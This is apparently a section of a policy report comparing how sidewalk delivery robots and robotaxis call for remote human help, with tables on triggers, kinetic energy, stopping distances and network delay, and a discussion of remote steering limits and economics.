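Every company that answered the senator said its software would reject dangerous advice, and the senator's office argues that the school bus case casts doubt on this. The assurance is probably true in a narrower sense, because a car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and reject one that would hit a cyclist. But the car in the school bus case had asked about the signals because it was unsure, so it had little to check the answer against. Similarly, Serve's emergency brake can stop a robot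 that is about to hit something, but it would not necessarily stop one that an operator sends through police tape.

Sometimes the software does not recognize a problem. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and a day later another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* that the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways starting November 11, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Similar incidents had already led to a pause in May.

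Waymo says that the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It is unclear from public accounts whether any of the cars had asked for help. Asking in time would be harder on a freeway than at the cones in Waymo's 2024 example, because a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 145 meters while it waits five seconds for an answer. A sidewalk robot at walking speed would travel about nine meters, so its software can recognize a closure late and still ask in time. Low speed doesn't help if the robot fails to recognize the closure, as with the Serve robot that drove into the bus shelter.

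### Trigger by trigger

The table compares the usual response to each trigger. Sidewalk companies differ a good deal, and most of the robotaxi column comes from Waymo.

| Trigger | What the sidewalk robot does | What the robotaxi does | Who acts | What a wait costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | Waits at the curb, then crosses alone or with a person's help | Drives through alone, but may ask about a dark signal or a school bus | Robot or operator; car, sometimes after an agent's answer | A late delivery at the curb; a blocked intersection for the car |
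| Blocked path | Reroutes, waits or calls | Asks which lane is closed, or for a path around | Operator advises or steers; agent advises and the car drives | Pedestrians may have no way past; traffic builds up behind the car |
| Impact | Serve's robot alerts a supervisor at once; others have said little | Waymo's car alerts an agent and pulls over | Supervisor, then an incident team; agent, then emergency services | An injured person may wait for help in either case |
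| Interference by people | Yields or stops; some robots sound an alarm | Stops; police can take over the car | Operator, passer-by or field worker; agent and police | Damage or lost food; a passenger who may be stuck or frightened |
| Lost connection | Full rules unpublished; Serve says its robots can operate safely on their own | Keeps driving until it finds a place to pull over | Robot, then a field worker; car, then a roadside crew | A blocked sidewalk or road, depending on where the vehicle stops |

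Sidewalk robots and robotaxis are most alike after an impact. Waymo says a collision alert should reach its staff in about a tenth of a second, and the car should pull over whether or not anyone confirms the collision. When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica at an initial speed of 17 miles per hour, it stopped in its lane. According to the NTSB, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it stayed until police arrived. The child reported minor injuries.

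A useful model for sidewalk companies is to stop, get a person on the line, call for help, and then move the vehicle to a safe place nearby. The Starship robot that hit a pedestrian twice at Arizona State University did not follow that sequence.

Police officers can move a robotaxi by getting in and driving it. In early 2026 a Waymo car stopped at the scene of a shooting, and an officer got in after about 30 seconds. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), the officer then needed nearly a minute, with Waymo's help, to switch off the automated system and drive the car away. Police can lift or push a small delivery robot, though a heavier one is harder to move.

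The letters to the Senate contain little about deliberate obstruction or vandalism, so the comparison is weakest on those points. They are more specific about lost connections than anything from a sidewalk company. Aurora adds that if nobody answers a truck's request for any reason, the truck should still stay safe, for example by pulling off the freeway. The same rule would suit a sidewalk robot, which should know where to wait if nobody answers.

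### Energy, stopping and delay

One physical reason to treat a delivery robot differently from a car is kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed. Stopping distance also grows with the square of the speed, while the distance covered during a network delay grows in proportion to speed.

The figures below assume braking at 0.5 g, the rate Serve matches its robots to, and a half-second delay. This delay is about the median round trip between a Waymo car and an agent in the Philippines, based on Waymo's figure of 250 milliseconds each way.

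| Vehicle | Speed | Energy | Distance to stop | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 lb robot | 4 mph | 58 joules | 0.3 m | 0.9 m |
| 220 lb robot | 11 mph | 1,200 joules | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 2,300 kg car | 2 mph | 920 joules | 0.1 m | 0.4 m |
| 2,300 kg car | 10 mph | 23,000 joules | 2.0 m | 2.2 m |
| 2,300 kg car | 25 mph | 144,000 joules | 13 m | 5.6 m |

The first row supports what Starship's Ahti Heinla said in ASME's *Using Robots to Deliver the Goods*, that a robot moving at 4 miles per hour can stop "within inches". The robot needs about 13 inches, while a car at 70 miles per hour, which Heinla used as a comparison, needs about 100 meters at the same braking rate.

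At 25 miles per hour, a car has about 2,500 times the kinetic energy of the 80-pound robot at walking speed, which is consistent with Serve's estimate of over a thousand times. The estimate does not hold for a fast robot. The second row uses the 11-mile-per-hour top speed of Serve's newer model and assumes the robot weighs 220 pounds with cargo. The car then has only about 120 times as much energy as the robot, and would have to go faster than 70 miles per hour to have a thousand times as much.

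When someone is steering remotely, their reaction time adds to the half-second delay. Streeter, Serve's head of safety, writes that people typically respond to a signal in less than a second when focused and in up to two seconds when distracted. If the operator takes one second to react, the robot traveling at 4 miles per hour needs about three meters to stop after a hazard appears. The robot at 11 miles per hour needs nearly ten meters, and the car at 25 miles per hour needs about 30.

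A robot that needs three meters to stop can't stop in time if a child steps out of a doorway two meters ahead. Even a slow robot must therefore be able to brake without waiting for the operator, as Serve's can.

### Where lower stakes help

One argument is that the stakes are lower for sidewalk robots than for robotaxis, so the robots can wait longer before calling for help and people can safely steer them. This is mostly right on a wide sidewalk. A stopped robot has no kinetic energy, people can walk around it, and a two-minute wait for an operator mainly delays the food. A software designer can reasonably let the robot try several routes before it calls for help.

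Even a low-energy collision can cause harm. The robot's 58 joules are about the energy of a seven-kilogram bowling ball dropped from 85 centimeters, but a fall adds much more. When a 70-kilogram person falls from standing, their center of mass drops about 80 centimeters, which releases roughly 550 joules, nearly ten times the robot's energy. A gentle push that makes an elderly person lose balance could cause a serious injury. A robot should therefore bring in a remote human quickly after an impact, even if it was moving slowly.

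When a sidewalk robot is in a road, its own energy and stopping distance matter much less than those of an approaching car. At 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes at 0.5 g needs about 38 meters to stop, so the driver must notice a knee-high machine from that far away, perhaps at dusk. A stopped Waymo car is easier to see because it is tall and can flash its hazard lights. The robot is fragile, but it can still hurt others by making them brake or swerve, as when bus passengers fell in Tallinn.

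A sidewalk robot in a traffic lane needs a trigger for requesting help that is at least as strict as a robotaxi's. If it can't get out of the road by itself, waiting even ten seconds to call someone would be hard to justify. Its small size helps, though, because it needs much less room to leave the lane.

The low-energy argument also fails when a robot blocks a curb ramp. The Starship robot that blocked Emily Ackerman's way out of a Pittsburgh street was standing still. Triggers for requesting help should depend on where the robot is and who cannot get past it, as well as on how fast it moves.

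### Steering from afar

Robotaxi companies are much more reluctant than sidewalk companies to let remote staff steer. Motional, Nuro, Zoox, Aurora and May Mobility all wrote that their remote staff cannot drive a vehicle. Waymo has one tool that comes close, which lets an agent prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, at a fixed steering angle, to get fully off a high-speed road. As of February 2026, the company had never used it outside training.

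Tesla is the exception because its staff can take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at 2 miles per hour or less, and can drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. Tesla says this lets them get a car out of a bad position without waiting for a worker or the police.

These limits make a car more like a sidewalk robot. At 2 miles per hour, a car has less kinetic energy than the 220-pound robot at 11. At 10 miles per hour, it still has about 400 times the kinetic energy of the 80-pound robot at 4, so the speed limit alone doesn't make it as safe. The main problem with remote driving is how far the vehicle travels during a delay, and a lower speed shortens that distance. The Markey report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 25 miles per hour covers more than three meters, and a robot at walking speed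 covers about half a meter.

Direct steering of a slow robot is therefore defensible, and Tesla's reason for allowing it applies to sidewalk robots too. A remote operator can steer a stranded robot the last two meters out of a road when advice might not be enough. Steering a robot along a whole block is harder to defend, because each extra meter depends on the operator's attention and on the mobile network. The network delay is small, but a distracted operator may notice a hazard much too late.

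Robotaxi companies can also do without remote driving more easily because their cars are more capable. Waymo's agents can send a car one word and let it work out the steering. A sidewalk robot with fewer sensors and weaker software may need a person to steer it around a parked van, even if its maker would prefer to send advice.

### Passengers, money and speed

A delivery robot has no passenger who might panic, feel ill or need to get out, so a company can leave it stopped for longer. But a passenger can also report a problem. Tesla's remote staff respond to riders as well as to the car, and Waymo's support team contacts riders when the software detects that a trip has been interrupted. The Coco robot that broke down on the tracks in Miami had no rider to report the problem, only an Uber Eats driver who happened to be nearby.

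The most visible problem with a stopped robotaxi is that it can block a traffic lane. A stopped sidewalk robot doesn't, but on a narrow sidewalk it can block a wheelchair user. California's utilities commission defines a robotaxi "stoppage event" as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. A city could apply the same definition to sidewalk robots. Waymo warns that it is often impossible to know without expert review whether the help was necessary, but a city mostly needs to know how long the path was blocked.

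A remote worker probably supports more revenue at a robotaxi company than at a sidewalk robot company. If a Waymo ride costs $15, which is a guess, an agent who covers 34 rides an hour supports about $500 of fares. Serve Robotics said in its report for 2023 that a food robot could make at most 20 to 30 deliveries in a 12-hour day, so a supervisor with four robots could support at most ten an hour, each probably worth less than a ride. A robotaxi company can therefore afford to have someone answer questions the car might have settled alone, while a sidewalk company has a strong reason to let the robot wait before asking.

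Serve wrote in the same report that experts thought self-driving cars were "many years away from scaled, profitable operation", while delivery robots would scale rapidly. Waymo now gives more than half a million rides a week, which helps it staff a large pool of agents around the clock.

Speed is the difference most likely to shrink. Serve's robots could reach 7 miles per hour in early 2024, and the newer model can reach 11. Streeter writes that the robots go fast only where the risk is low, and slow down near blind corners and in crowds. That is sensible while the software is driving, but if a supervisor takes over at full speed, the robot needs about ten meters to stop, and Tesla does not let its remote staff drive a car that fast. Serve has not said whether a supervisor can drive a robot at its top speed. A company that allows remote steering should limit it to walking pace, because the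 robot would then travel less than a meter during a half-second delay.
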